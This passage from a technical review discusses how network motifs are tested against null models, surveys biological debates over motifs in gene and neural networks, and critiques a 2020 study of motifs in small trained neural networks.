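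Goñi, Corominas-Murtra and colleagues (2010) compare four swap-based methods in *Exploring the randomness of Directed Acyclic Networks*. Two keep each unit's in-degree and out-degree, while the other two keep only its total number of connections and redraw their directions. One method of each kind also preserves the sizes of the network's separate pieces. Goñi and colleagues applied all four to the worm's cell lineage, a network of PhD students and advisers, and a citation network, and measured how the degrees of connected units were related. The real networks were generally more ordered than the random ones with redrawn directions, but close to the random ones that kept each unit's in-degree and out-degree. They did not count motifs, but the relation between connected units' degrees determines how many paths a network contains, so the choice of method could also change whether a path counts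 as a motif.

Their methods for keeping the in-degrees and out-degrees also infer the order from the wiring, which is risky in a pruned neural network. The program repeatedly removes all units that have no outgoing connections left, and each round of removals defines a layer. In the 31-20-10-4 network at 20% density, a unit in the second hidden layer has a 0.8⁴ = 41% chance of having lost all four of its outgoing connections, so the program would put about four of the ten units in the same layer as the outputs. The designer of a neural network knows its layers, so supplying them directly is safer.

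### When the Z-score is undefined

If the random networks keep both the layers and the degrees of the real network, some patterns can't be tested. As the previous section showed, the degrees alone determine the counts of all three three-unit patterns and all four stars in a strictly layered network. Every random network therefore contains exactly as many of each as the real one, and the Z-score for each is 0/0, as it is in a fully connected network.

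An undefined score is different from a score of zero, which means that the count varies among the random networks and the real network's count is average. If a program prints zero in both cases, readers will mistake patterns that could not be tested for patterns that were tested and found to be average. Only the four paths, the bi-fan and the diamond can have a meaningful score against this null model.

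*Network motifs come in sets*, by Ginoza and Mugler (2009), shows how the same constraint works in networks that do contain feedforward loops. When a swap breaks a feedforward loop in the *E. coli* network, it usually adds one chain, one converging pattern and one diverging pattern. During the first 1,000 swaps in a sample run, all four counts changed by the same amount. The Z-scores of the other three patterns were therefore almost exactly the negative of the feedforward loop's score, so the four large scores amounted to a single finding.

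Suppose a researcher compares a strictly layered network with random networks that keep its degrees but not its layers. The swaps that produce the random networks create feedforward loops and reduce the number of open patterns, so chains, converging patterns and diverging patterns may all look like motifs in the layered network. All three results would mostly reflect the fact that a strictly layered network cannot contain feedforward loops. The bi-fan is less affected. Ginoza and Mugler found that its count was not strongly tied to that of any other four-unit pattern in either *E. coli* or yeast.

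A very small standard deviation can also make the Z-score misleading, which is a risk with nearly full masks. If the random networks contain 1,000 copies of a pattern on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, a real network with 1,005 copies has a Z-score of 10. Yet the surplus is only 0.5%, which would not meet the 10% requirement in the original definition of a motif.

### When the null model is too strict

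Training can change the degrees, so a null model that preserves the trained degrees treats an effect of learning as background. Suppose the 124 connections between the input and the first hidden layer are initially spread at random over all 31 inputs. Only ten inputs are useful, and after training all 124 connections come from those ten. If the connections are otherwise random, the expected number of bi-fans between the two layers rises from 136 to 1,240.

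The trained network has far more bi-fans than the random networks in a layered null. A layered degree-preserving null keeps the same ten busy inputs in every random network, so its average count is also high and the Z-score is close to zero. Both results are correct. Learning increased the number of bi-fans by selecting inputs, and there is no sign that it favoured the bi-fan as a circuit. Someone who saw only the second result could wrongly conclude that training had not changed the motif count.

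An early study of social networks avoided this mistake. Fosdick and colleagues recount that in the 1930s the psychiatrist Jacob Moreno and his colleague Helen Jennings asked 26 girls at a New York training school to name their three preferred dining companions. They compared the answers with seven networks they had randomised by hand. In these networks, every girl still made three choices, but how often others chose her could vary. If they had fixed that number too, their comparison could not have shown that some girls were unusually popular.

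Ecologists have argued about a closely related choice for more than 40 years. In 1975, Jared Diamond studied which bird species lived on which islands of the Bismarck Archipelago, and argued that some species kept others out. Edward Connor and Daniel Simberloff replied that he should compare the pattern with random arrangements that kept the number of species on each island and the number of islands for each species. A table of species and islands has the same form as a mask between two layers, so their proposal is the layered degree-preserving null for one pair of layers. Keeping these numbers guards against mistaking widespread species for evidence of competition. But if competition also reduces the number of islands a species occupies, keeping that number hides part of the effect. Biologists later disagreed in a similar way about whether random versions of the worm's nervous system should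 keep the distances between neurons.

For a trained network, it therefore makes sense to report both layered null models. A surplus that appears only against the looser model comes from the degrees, and the next step is to compare the degrees before and after training. If it also appears against the stricter model, it reflects a finer arrangement of connections, though not necessarily a learned one.

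### Fitting a model built from patterns

Another approach fits a generative model that builds networks from whole copies of patterns as well as single connections, rather than testing patterns one at a time against a null model. The best model is the one that describes the real network in the fewest bits. Bi-fans enter the description only if listing them as units takes fewer bits than listing their connections separately. The compression-based method of Bénichou and colleagues, mentioned in the first section, takes this approach.

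This method has two advantages over Z-scores. It compares patterns as alternative explanations of the same connections, so four linked counts are less likely to appear as four discoveries. It also lists the copies of each pattern, which a researcher can then examine or remove from the network.

We still have to choose which features of the network the random comparison keeps. Suppose the 124 connections between the input and the first hidden layer include 20 bi-fans that share no connections. Specifying which 124 of the 620 possible connections are present takes log₂ C(620,124) ≈ 443 bits. Listing the 20 bi-fans takes 268 bits and listing the remaining 44 connections takes 225, for a total of 493. The bi-fans make the description 50 bits longer, so when the model already specifies the layers, the shorter description omits them.

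A model without layers takes 1,028 bits to locate all 172 connections among 4,160 possible places. Listing the same 20 bi-fans as units reduces the total to 1,011 bits. Naming the pattern and the number of copies adds about 13 bits, which leaves a saving of about 4. The bi-fan would therefore count as a motif in this network under the unlayered model, but not under the layered one.

With a generative model, the researcher can test whether to specify each unit's degree instead of fixing the degrees in advance. Specifying them uses bits, so the test is whether including them makes the total description of the network shorter. In the example with ten useful inputs, a good model would probably record the uneven degrees and list few or no bi-fans. That description would correctly identify the form of the change, but because it covers only the finished network, it could not show whether training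 had caused the change.

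## How did biologists argue the same question about genes and neurons?

Since 2004, biologists have argued whether the motifs in gene networks and nervous systems are common because they are useful. Critics soon showed that wiring rules unrelated to function can produce the same motifs. The best evidence for function comes from simulations, where researchers can change a network's task and see whether its motifs change too. Some of these methods would work better on trained neural networks than on cells.

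### Motifs from wiring neighbours together

In a 2004 comment in *Science*, Artzy-Randrup and colleagues pointed out that neurons in the worm *C. elegans* tend to connect to their neighbours, while the random networks used for comparison ignored distance. To show why this matters, they placed 900 points on a 30 × 30 grid and connected them at random, with a probability that fell with distance. They then compared this network with 2,000 shuffled versions that kept every point's degrees. The feedforward loop, the bi-fan and the diamond all had Z-scores above 2, as they do in the worm, although the wiring rule favoured none of them.

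If A connects to B and B connects to C over short distances, A and C must also be fairly close, so a direct connection between them is more likely than usual. Shuffling scatters the connections across the grid and breaks up these local clusters.

Artzy-Randrup and colleagues also grew networks by attaching each new point preferentially to points that already had many connections. The feedforward loop was always significantly over-represented when connections ran from older points to newer ones, and significantly under-represented when they chose the directions at random. A researcher who read the Z-scores as signs of selection would conclude that evolution had selected for the loop in the first case and against it in the second, though neither network had evolved.

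Milo, Itzkovitz and colleagues (2004) replied in the same issue, in *Response to comment on "Network motifs"*. According to a forum user's summary (Pythagorean, in *Coevolution of spatial and synaptic distribution of neurons in C elegans*), they argued that the neurons' positions were themselves a product of selection. If so, a null model that preserves distance hides some of selection's effect. However, neurons might have evolved to sit close together because this saves wiring or speeds up signals, in which case the resulting motifs would be a product of selection but not selected for what they compute.

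Itzkovitz and Alon gave a more detailed answer in *Subgraphs and network motifs in geometric networks* by calculating how often each small pattern occurs when connections depend only on distance. If such a network doubles in size while each point keeps the same average number of connections, the number of feedforward loops doubles, whereas in a random network without distances it stays the same. So in a large enough distance-based network, every pattern with at least as many connections as points becomes a motif. Most real networks have only some of these motifs, so distance alone predicts too many.

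A model based on distance alone also predicts three feedforward loops for every three-unit cycle, the ratio expected when the arrows in a triangle point at random. The worm has about 22 feedforward loops per cycle. Itzkovitz and Alon accounted for this by adding a preferred direction to the model, which might represent the flow of signals from sensory neurons, mostly in the head, to motor neurons. If the points lie along a line and each connection points forward with probability a, the ratio of cycles to feedforward loops is a(1 − a) / (1 − a(1 − a)). A ratio of 1 to 22 requires about 95% of connections to point forward.

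This preferred direction is the closest biological counterpart to the layers of a neural network. In the full worm network, two four-neuron patterns with identical degrees occurred in a ratio of 0.84 to 1, close to the 0.8 that the one-way model predicted. But the model could not explain why many pairs of neurons connect in both directions. It also failed for strong connections, those with at least five synapses, where the same ratio was only 0.08. Itzkovitz and Alon took this as a sign that function had shaped the strong connections. That goes further than the evidence, because the failure of one model that leaves out function doesn't rule out others.

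### Motifs as by-products of growth

Gene networks grow partly by duplication, in which a cell's descendants inherit an extra copy of a gene. The copy initially has the same regulators and targets as the original. Duplicating a gene that regulates ten others produces two regulators with ten shared targets, which form C(10,2) = 45 bi-fans. Duplicating the middle gene of a chain turns the chain into a diamond. *Convergent Evolutionary Paths in Biological and Technological Networks* illustrates how duplication and the addition of single links can build several common motifs from a very simple starting network.

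Ricard Solé and Sergi Valverde have developed this into a general argument against reading motifs as designs. They compare motifs to spandrels, the roughly triangular spaces that form between adjacent arches whether or not the builder wants them. In *Evolving complexity* (2019), they call on biologists to reconsider whether selection and design principles are the main forces that shape networks.

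The evidence on whether duplication produced the motifs is mixed. The review *Graph Theory and Networks in Biology* describes a study in which the motifs in the gene networks of yeast and *E. coli* had not arisen through duplication. The researchers considered this evidence for natural selection. But *In Search of the Biological Significance of Modular Structures in Protein Networks* cites later studies suggesting that duplication and mutation could produce motifs, and that the abundance of feedforward loops might be an evolutionary by-product. Even ruling out duplication would not establish selection, because a preferred direction or local wiring could still produce the motifs.

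*Network motifs and their origins* (Stone, Simberloff and Artzy-Randrup, 2019) traces the motif test to the dispute over island birds and the ecological work that followed. By 1992, ecologists were using the same Z-score to assess counts of "checkerboards", in which each of two species lives on an island where the other is absent. A surplus suggested that the species were competing.

However, checkerboards are related to bi-fans. Suppose two species each live on r islands and share s of them. The pair forms (r − s)² checkerboards. If the same table were a mask between two layers, the pair would also form s(s − 1)/2 bi-fans. When every species occupies the same number of islands and the island totals are fixed, each additional bi-fan in the whole table comes with two more checkerboards. In the two four-by-four arrangements from the second section, the one with two bi-fans has 16 checkerboards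 and the one with none has 12. The same surplus of checkerboards can therefore suggest that some species avoid each other or that groups of species share the same islands.

Better null models can also strengthen the case for function. In *Artefacts in statistical analyses of network motifs*, Beber and colleagues (2012) catalogued mismatches between real networks and the random networks they are compared with. In *E. coli*'s network of chemical reactions, motifs correlated strongly with the reactions the cell needs to survive only after the team removed more and more of these mismatches.

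### One pattern, many behaviours

Experiments have shown that some motifs are useful in living cells. Mangan, Zaslaver and Alon (2003) tested the feedforward loop that controls how *E. coli* uses the sugar arabinose. They switched a chemical signal on and off and tracked the response with a fluorescent protein. The genes responded after a delay when the signal arrived but without a delay when it was removed, as expected from the filtering mechanism described in the first section. Even Artzy-Randrup and colleagues acknowledged that such work had shown certain motifs to be useful. These experiments don't show why feedforward loops are common, because a loop that arose as a by-product could filter signals equally well.

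Generalising from one copy of a motif to the rest is also risky. In *Network motifs: structure does not determine function*, Ingram, Stumpf and Stark (2006) simulated five versions of the bi-fan, based on examples from yeast. Each simulation used about 30 equations to follow the genes and the molecules they produce. The versions differed in which connections activated or repressed their targets and in how the targets combined their inputs.

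With steady inputs, one version of the bi-fan passed its two inputs through to its two outputs. In another, an output gene required both inputs, while in a third, with the same wiring and activating connections, either input was enough. Brief or staggered inputs produced further differences in the timing and strength of the responses. Ingram and colleagues concluded that the bi-fan has no characteristic behaviour.

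Payne and Wagner extended the point to every possible three-gene circuit in a simple model. Each gene is either on or off, and a rule sets its next state for each of the eight combinations of the three genes' states. That gives 2⁸ = 256 rules per gene and 256³, or nearly 17 million, circuits. In *Function does not follow form in gene regulatory circuits*, they report that each of the 104 wiring patterns, counting those in which genes regulate themselves, could perform at least 12 functions, and 93 of them could perform more than a hundred.

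Ahnert and Fink (2016), in *Form and function in gene regulatory networks*, answered that this defines function too narrowly. They examined the same 104 patterns but asked how the possible starting states divide among the final behaviours, and how many different lengths of repeating cycle a pattern can produce. They found that wiring does determine these general properties. Both results can be right, because wiring can limit the kinds of behaviour a circuit can have without determining which one it has.

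None of this rules out selection for motifs. Evolution could favour a pattern because it is versatile, just as engineers use transistors in many circuits.

The signs of the connections, meaning which ones activate and which repress, may be more informative than the wiring alone. A feedforward loop has three connections, so it has eight possible combinations of signs. *Dynamic Properties of Network Motifs Contribute to Biological Network Organization* notes that only two of the eight are abundant in *E. coli* and yeast, even though all eight are equally stable, meaning that they settle back after a disturbance. Neither wiring nor stability can therefore explain the difference in abundance. A general surplus of activating connections might explain it, so the signs also need to be compared with a null model.

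### Evolving networks for a known task

Researchers rarely know exactly which tasks shaped a living network, but in a simulation they can choose the task and then count the motifs that evolve.

Kashtan and Alon (2005) evolved model networks towards either a fixed goal or changing goals that shared the same subproblems. According to the survey *Higher-Order Networks Representation and Learning* (2024), the networks with a fixed goal had less significant motifs and were less modular, meaning that they divided less clearly into independent parts. Kashtan and Alon found similar results in small neural networks. Both groups of networks had a task, so having a task was not enough to produce strong motifs. Training usually has a single fixed goal, so these results give some reason to doubt that ordinary trained networks will have strong motifs.

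Knabe, Nehaniv and Schilstra (2008), in *Do Motifs Reflect Evolved Function?*, found even less support for function. They evolved one group of model gene networks to produce a single behaviour and another to produce two. Motif counts differed more within each group than between the groups. They also damaged the networks, as they had in an earlier study (Knabe, Nehaniv and Schilstra, in *The Essential Motif that wasn't there*), and found no sign that motifs mattered more to a network's behaviour than arbitrary patterns. Particular patterns became favoured only in networks so small that a single motif made up the whole network.

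In *Feed-forward regulation adaptively evolves via dynamics rather than topology*, Xiong, Lancaster and colleagues got a clearer result with a narrower task. They selected simulated gene networks for ignoring short, spurious signals, the function usually proposed for the feedforward loop. Working feedforward loops evolved readily under this selection, but not in control simulations without it. The controls matter because they had the same mutations and the same opportunities to produce loops by accident.

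Diamonds also evolved as filters, with one fast route and one slow one. Selection for a function can therefore favour more than one pattern, and which pattern appears may depend on what the rest of the system allows. For example, a strictly layered network allows only the diamond.

### Sampling networks that perform a task

An evolved network reflects both its task and the procedure that evolved it. Burda, Krzywicki and colleagues set out to separate the two in *Motifs emerge from function in model gene regulatory networks* (2011). They sampled from all the networks that could perform a task, including those that would be hard to evolve, and asked whether networks that perform different tasks have different motifs.

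Their main model has 16 genes. Each gene can influence every gene, including itself, so there are 16² = 256 possible interactions. A binding site of 12 DNA letters determines the strength of each interaction. The better the site matches the protein that binds to it, the more often the protein is attached. At full production, a protein is attached to a site with three mismatched letters 71% of the time, but to a site with four mismatches only 25%. A gene is active when at least one activating protein is attached to it and no repressing protein is.

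Each network had one of two kinds of task:

- The first was to hold two, three or four different patterns of gene activity steady. Eight genes are active in each pattern.
- The second was to repeat a cycle of eight patterns. The genes form a ring, and the block of active genes moves two places at each step.

The total distance D between a network's activity and its target patterns measures how badly the network performs. Burda and colleagues gave each network a weight of exp(−20D), so increasing D by 0.1 reduces the weight to e⁻² ≈ 14% of its former value. Their program started from a random network and repeatedly changed a letter or a sign at random. It kept every change that improved performance, and kept a harmful one with a probability equal to the ratio of the new weight to the old. Over a long run, such a program visits networks in proportion to their weights.

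This procedure was necessary because random networks almost never work. Burda and colleagues generated millions of them, and none performed well. A random string has three or fewer mismatches about once in 2,550 tries, so a random network has an average of 0.1 strong interactions among its 256 interactions. The working networks needed between 15 and 29 strong interactions on average, depending on the task.

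Biologists have to decide which interactions to count, which is also a difficulty in turning a trained network into a graph. Burda and colleagues removed each interaction in turn rather than using a cut-off for strength. They kept an interaction in the graph only if the program rejected its removal five times in a row. The graph therefore contains the interactions that the network needs for its task, but it can miss two interactions that back each other up.

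They searched about 1,000 networks for each task. The table gives the average number of copies per network for the most prominent patterns. The diamonds and the four-gene loops each appear in two versions with different signs.

| Pattern | Two steady patterns | Three steady patterns | Four steady patterns | Cycle |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Two genes that repress each other and activate themselves | 0.71 | 2.36 | 2.98 | 0 |
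| Diamond, first version | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.45 |
| Diamond, second version | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.17 |
| Four-gene loop, first version | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.53 |
| Four-gene loop, second version | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.68 |
| Bi-fan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.30 |

Shuffled networks with the same degrees averaged fewer than 0.2 copies of each pattern. The difference between the tasks is better evidence, because the genes, possible interactions and sampling procedure were the same for both tasks. They therefore cannot explain why bi-fans and diamonds appeared for only one.

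The motifs also make sense for their tasks. Two genes that repress each other act as a switch, because whichever is active keeps the other off. A larger number of steady patterns requires more switches. In the cycle, newly active genes have to turn off the ones they replace, and every motif found for that task includes at least one repressing interaction. However, the four-gene loops need the rest of the network to produce a cycle, so a motif can be specific to a task without performing it alone.

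The networks shared these motifs even though their overall wiring varied widely. For four steady patterns, the most common arrangement of essential interactions accounted for less than 1% of the sample. This variety may partly explain why Knabe and colleagues found no convergence. They compared whole evolved networks, in which interactions that contribute little could hide a common core.

Burda and colleagues showed that the task can determine the motifs. They did not count motifs in networks without a task, so their study does not show how many copies the model would produce in that case. Their definition of an essential interaction depends on performance, so it has little meaning for such networks.

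### Keeping the wiring and shuffling the signs

The worm's nervous system is still the main biological test case. In *Signed motif analysis of the Caenorhabditis elegans neuronal network*, Szilagyi, Gulyas and colleagues (2026) tested whether excitatory and inhibitory connections were arranged at random within the worm's wiring. They kept all 3,638 chemical connections among 297 neurons in place, which avoided the dispute over the wiring itself.

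They predicted each connection's sign from the chemical that the sending neuron releases and the receptors on the receiving neuron. This gave 1,555 excitatory and 553 inhibitory connections, and left 1,530 unknown. They made 1,000 random networks, each time shuffling the chemicals among the neurons and predicting the signs again. With three possible labels per connection, there were 710 three-neuron patterns to test, so they corrected for the number of tests.

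When they counted patterns inside larger ones, 49 were significantly over-represented and eight under-represented (the abstract divides the 57 into 56 and one). Negative feedback, in which a loop of three neurons contains one inhibitory connection, had a Z-score of 5.1. Two kinds of feedforward loop, each with one route that is excitatory overall and one that is inhibitory overall, had Z-scores of 4.2 and 3.1.

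The feedforward loop with three excitatory connections also scored 3.1, but its count fell significantly when Szilagyi and colleagues changed 10% of the signs at random. They therefore warn against treating it as a core feature of the worm. This test seems too harsh, because the count would probably fall even if the original surplus were real. Only 0.9³ = 73% of such loops would keep all three signs, and few new ones would replace the rest because inhibitory connections are much less common than excitatory ones.

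A simpler null model, which shuffled the signs directly among the connections, raised the number of significant patterns from 57 to 373 and changed two patterns from over-represented to under-represented. One likely reason for the larger total is that a neuron's outgoing connections depend on the same chemical, so their signs tend to agree. Shuffling the signs separately destroys this agreement, so any pattern that depends on it looks unusual.

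The two null models test only whether the signs are independent of the wiring. Neither can explain why the worm has so many feedforward loops, because every random network has as many as the worm. Szilagyi and colleagues therefore leave the biological function of each pattern to future experiments.

### Which methods carry over to trained networks?

Several of the biological explanations have no counterpart in an ordinary feedforward network. Its units have no physical positions, and training does not duplicate them. It also computes each layer once per input, so a feedforward loop has no delay with which to filter out brief signals. Stability doesn't help explain which patterns are common either, because *Dynamic Properties of Network Motifs* gives every pattern without cycles the same top score.

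The dispute over whether to preserve neurons' positions is also easier to resolve for artificial networks. Natural selection may have shaped the positions of biological neurons, but a designer normally fixes an artificial network's layers before training, so a null model can keep the layers without discounting anything that training could have produced. Keeping the trained degrees is still risky, for the reason given in the previous section.

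Sign shuffling also works well for artificial networks, and the simpler version is appropriate because an artificial unit can have both positive and negative outgoing weights. A researcher would keep the mask and shuffle the signs of the remaining weights between each pair of layers. If the starting weights are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, and the mask depends only on their size, the signs before training show no pattern beyond chance, so the layers alone cannot create one. Shuffling signs would also make the three-unit patterns testable in a strictly layered network, where the degrees determine their unsigned counts. A surplus after training would be evidence that training had arranged the signs, but not that the pattern was useful.

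Biologists can seldom repeat evolution, but researchers can train the same neural network many times. Artzy-Randrup and colleagues suggested testing whether different organisms use the same motif for the same function. The equivalent test for neural networks is to train many of them from different random starting weights, some on one task and some on another, and compare their motifs. Networks without a meaningful task would serve as controls, like the unselected populations of Xiong and colleagues.

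Researchers could extend the sampling method of Burda and colleagues to a small neural network. A program would change the weights at random and favour settings with a low error, for example by sampling them in proportion to exp(−f × error). The 31-20-10-4 network has only 860 weights and 34 added constants, compared with 3,072 letters and 256 signs in the 16-gene model, but each step would require measuring the error over many examples. If f were zero, the task would have no effect, and the program would sample networks constrained only by their layers and the assumed range of weights. The researchers could then count motifs after keeping the same number of the largest weights in every network.

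That would supply the comparison missing from the gene study. The architecture would be enough to explain the diamonds if they were equally common with and without the task, but function would have to be part of the explanation if they became more common only for certain tasks. Comparing the sampled networks with trained ones would show how much the training procedure adds. This kind of sampling is too slow for networks with millions of weights, so the practical substitute is repeated training on different tasks.

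## What did the 2020 study of small trained networks find, and could it tell the explanations apart?

Zambra and colleagues found that two four-unit patterns, the bi-fan and the diamond, were unusually common in their trained networks, whatever the task or the starting weights. But both patterns were already unusually common before training. The most likely reason is that the comparison ignored the layers, so the study cannot show whether learning made either pattern common.

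### Small networks, easy tasks

The main network is the 31-20-10-4 network described in earlier sections. Zambra and colleagues also trained versions with two hidden layers of 20 units and versions with two hidden layers of 30. To test whether the structure of the data affects the motifs, they created two artificial data sets, each with 31 features and four classes.

The binary tree data set arranges the features in a tree of five levels, with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 nodes. The top node is +1 or −1 at random, and its value determines which of the two nodes below it is +1. Each lower level also has one +1 node, which is the left child of the +1 node above it 70% of the time and the right child 30% of the time. All other nodes are −1. The class depends on which of the four third-level nodes is +1. Zambra and colleagues compare this to a series of questions about living things, such as whether something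 can move and, if so, whether it swims.

The independent clusters data set divides the features into four groups. In each example one group is active, and its features take fixed values, such as 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4. All the other features are −1. Each group corresponds to one class, so all examples of a class are identical.

These tasks are very easy. The tree can produce only 16 different examples and the clusters only four, however many copies the program generates. In the tree data, each third-level feature is positive for exactly one class, and in the clusters data, each feature in a group is positive only when that group is active. Four separate chains, each running from one such input through one unit in each hidden layer to the correct output, would classify every example correctly. These chains use 12 connections and contain no bi-fans or diamonds. The tasks don't require either motif,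 though training may still find a solution that uses many of both.

All the networks reached 100% accuracy on their training data within a few passes. They started from weights chosen in one of three ways:

- The Normal scheme draws each weight independently from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1.
- The Xavier scheme also draws weights independently, but with a variance proportional to 1/(n_in + n_out), where n_in and n_out are the sizes of the two layers being joined. Connections between small layers therefore start with larger weights.
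- The orthogonal scheme draws random weights under a constraint. If we multiply the incoming weights of two units in the same layer pair by pair and add up the products, the total must be zero.

### From weights to scores

Before counting patterns, Zambra and colleagues removed the weak weights by the rule described in the first section. In their preprint, they fitted one curve for each scheme to the pooled weights from all layers of the untrained network and both trained ones. They set the cut-off at 0.55 of the curve's peak, which removes every weight within 1.09 standard deviations of zero. The published paper describes a similar fit to the pooled weights but gives no value for the cut-off.

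They then sorted the remaining weights by sign and strength, counting the 20% of each tail nearest the cut-off as mild, and used FANMOD to search the resulting graph for motifs of four and five units.

### What the search found

The four-unit significance profiles looked very similar across all three schemes and both data sets. In the preprint, Zambra and colleagues identify the two most significant patterns as the "diamond", ninth from the left on their axis, and the "bi-parallel", fifth from the left. In the second section, the bi-parallel was taken to be the bi-fan.

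The order of the patterns on the axis confirms this. A common way to number patterns is to write the table of connections as a string of ones and zeros, read it as a binary number, and take the smallest number that any ordering of the units gives. The ten patterns that layering allows have the numbers 14, 28, 74, 76, 204, 280, 328, 392, 904 and 2184. The seventh is the four-layer chain and the ninth is the diamond, matching the positions Zambra and colleagues report. The fifth, 204, is the bi-fan.

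The five-unit results were harder to interpret. One pattern, which Zambra and colleagues call the multi-layer perceptron motif and describe as a combination of diamonds, appeared in various forms across the conditions. Other patterns seemed specific to one data set or one scheme. The researchers could not say whether these differences came from the data, the starting weights or the randomness of training. Each architecture had only one random seed, so the study does not measure how much the profile varies between runs. Layering allows 42 five-unit patterns, and the three classes of connection split some of them into as many as 243 versions, which leaves many opportunities for differences to arise by chance.

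In the preprint, Zambra and colleagues searched for six-unit patterns, not the five-unit patterns used in the published version. They conceded that the most common ones had no clear relationship with the four-unit motifs, and saw this as a difficulty for the idea that networks build larger circuits out of smaller motifs. The published version omits this concession. The preprint's abstract also describes the final wiring as "primarily" shaped by learning, a claim the published abstract weakens by omitting "primarily".

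Zambra and colleagues also measured how far training had changed the weights that survived the cut-off. The table gives their average size.

| Scheme | Before training | After training on the tree | After training on the clusters |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Normal | 0.206 | 0.283 (+37%) | 0.254 (+23%) |
| Orthogonal | 0.346 | 0.370 (+7%) | 0.366 (+6%) |
| Xavier | 0.376 | 0.410 (+9%) | 0.390 (+4%) |

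Only the first increase, for the Normal scheme on the tree data, was statistically significant. The motif profile also changed most under the Normal scheme. Under the other two schemes, it was already sharp before training and changed little.

Finally, they trained a larger network, with layers of 784, 50, 50, 20 and 10 units, to recognise handwritten digits. Its four-unit profile resembled those of the small networks, and the multi-layer perceptron motif was prominent again.

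Zambra and colleagues present this consistency as a sign of robustness, and it does show that the result isn't limited to one small network. But it fits the architectural explanation better than the functional one. If training makes patterns common because a task needs them, we'd expect digits, trees and clusters to produce different profiles. The networks certainly all have layers with one-way connections. A defender of the functional explanation could reply that all classification needs the same basic circuits, but the four chains above are a counterexample for two of the three tasks.

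### The match with signalling networks in cells

Zambra and colleagues were struck that their two leading motifs are also the most common ones in transduction networks, which carry signals through a cell. In these networks, proteins called kinases activate other kinases, often in successive layers. In a simple model, the active share of a kinase is S/(1 + S), where S is a weighted sum of the activities of the kinases that act on it. Half of the kinase is active when S = 1. With two inputs, the straight line S = 1 separates input combinations that produce high activity from those that produce low activity.

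A unit in a neural network draws a similar line, because it also adds up weighted inputs and responds according to the total. Further layers can combine several lines into a more complicated region. Zambra and colleagues therefore suggest that cells and neural networks may process information with the same small circuits.

The analogy between a kinase and an artificial unit is sound, but it holds for every unit, regardless of how the network is wired. It shows that bi-fans and diamonds could be useful in both systems, but it doesn't show that they are common because they are useful.

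Layering alone can explain the whole match. Placing connections at random between neighbouring layers, as in the third section's untrained network, is enough to make bi-fans and diamonds more common than in random networks without layers. Kinase cascades are also layered, so the same two patterns would probably stand out if they were compared with unlayered random networks. Any two layered networks could match in this way, even if one of them had never learned or evolved anything.

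### What the reviewer asked

The journal published the paper's peer review, in which one anonymous reviewer asked, "Are the motifs simply related to the way the network is built?" Zambra and colleagues replied that the fixed, layered architecture could favour some motifs. They wrote that assessing this properly would need a deeper mathematical analysis of how probable each wiring is, which was beyond the paper's scope.

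The concession quoted in the first section comes from the published paper's section on combinatorial biases. That section also proposes two ways to find out whether the architecture explains the motifs. One is to study five-unit patterns further, and the other is to start a network with its rarest motifs and see whether training removes them.

The easiest test would have been to shuffle the connections between each pair of layers separately and recount the patterns, which requires no new mathematics or further training. Similar software had existed for years. *Sustained-input switches for transcription factors and microRNAs are central building blocks* (Megraw, Mukherjee and Ohler, 2013) introduced a program that shuffles each type of connection in a gene network separately, such as those from regulatory proteins to ordinary genes.

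The same reviewer pointed out that adapting the output layer can be enough for simple problems. Zambra and colleagues agreed that networks without hidden layers might solve their tasks, and added that the largest weight changes occurred in the final layer. As the second section showed, changes there would barely affect a motif count for the whole network.

### An untrained network should score about zero

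The untrained networks can be used to check the comparison itself. Under the Normal and Xavier schemes, each starting weight is independent of all the others, and all weights between the same two layers come from the same distribution. Connections between those layers therefore survive the cut-off independently and with the same probability. For a given number of survivors between two layers, every arrangement of them is equally likely.

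A layered null model places its connections the same way, so an untrained network is another random network from that model, and its Z-scores should average zero with a standard deviation of one. The same is true for a layered null model that also preserves degrees, because all arrangements with the same degrees are equally likely. It is also true after the connections are sorted by sign and strength, as long as the null model keeps the number of connections in each class between each pair of layers.

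With many patterns, a few would score 2 or 3 by chance, but these would differ from network to network. Zambra and colleagues instead report that the diamond and the bi-fan were the most significant patterns in the sharper initial profiles. Under the Xavier scheme, at least, no property of the weights could consistently favor these two over random wiring within the same layers, so the preference must come from the comparison used to score the patterns.

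The available information about the software supports the same conclusion. The published paper does not name the null model, and the preprint says only that the random networks follow the "local properties" of the original. *Stability from Structure* (van Nes, Bellomo and colleagues, 2008) reports that FANMOD swaps the ends of connections by default, keeping every unit's in-degree and out-degree. *NetMODE*, which presents a rival search program, describes three FANMOD options for handling two-way connections, but none of them uses layers.

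FANMOD can also restrict swaps to connections with the same label, as van Nes and colleagues note, so labels could in principle be used to preserve the layers. But FANMOD accepts at most seven labels. The main network would need nine, one for each combination of three strength classes and three pairs of layers. Zambra and colleagues describe labels only for strength. Their random networks almost certainly kept the degrees but let connections skip layers, run backwards or join two units in the same layer.

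The orthogonal scheme is a partial exception to the argument, because its weights are not independent. Suppose two hidden units both have strong positive weights from the same input. The products of the two units' weights must add up to zero over all inputs, so the units are more likely to have weights of opposite sign from another input. The starting weights alone should therefore make bi-fans with an odd number of negative connections more common than chance, before any training. By a rough estimate, these make up about 60% of the bi-fans among strong connections in the first layer of weights, instead of half.

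### How the starting weights change the profile

Layering alone cannot explain why the profile depended on the starting weights, because the layers were the same under every scheme. The profiles seem to have differed because the schemes left different numbers of connections after the cut-off.

Zambra and colleagues attribute the Normal scheme's flat initial profile to its small weights. These matter because the untrained network shares its cut-off with the trained ones, whose weights are larger. With a cut-off fitted to each network separately, the size of the weights alone should not matter, because multiplying them all by ten would multiply the cut-off by ten and leave the same graph.

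In the table of weight sizes, the surviving weights of the untrained Normal network average 0.206. For a bell curve with standard deviation 0.1, that is the average size of the largest 10% of weights, so only about 86 of the 860 connections survived. A cut-off fitted to the untrained network alone would have kept 27% of the connections.

The Xavier scheme also tends to give later layers larger weights, with a standard deviation of √(2/51) = 0.20 in the first layer, √(2/30) = 0.26 in the second and √(2/14) = 0.38 in the third. Pooled, the 860 weights have a standard deviation of 0.22, which puts the cut-off at 0.25. This cut-off keeps 21% of the connections in the first layer, 34% in the second and 52% in the third, or 222 in total. Their average size would be 0.37, close to the reported 0.376, which suggests that the published study used the preprint's cut-off. Adding the trained networks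 to the fit would lower the three shares by a percentage point or two.

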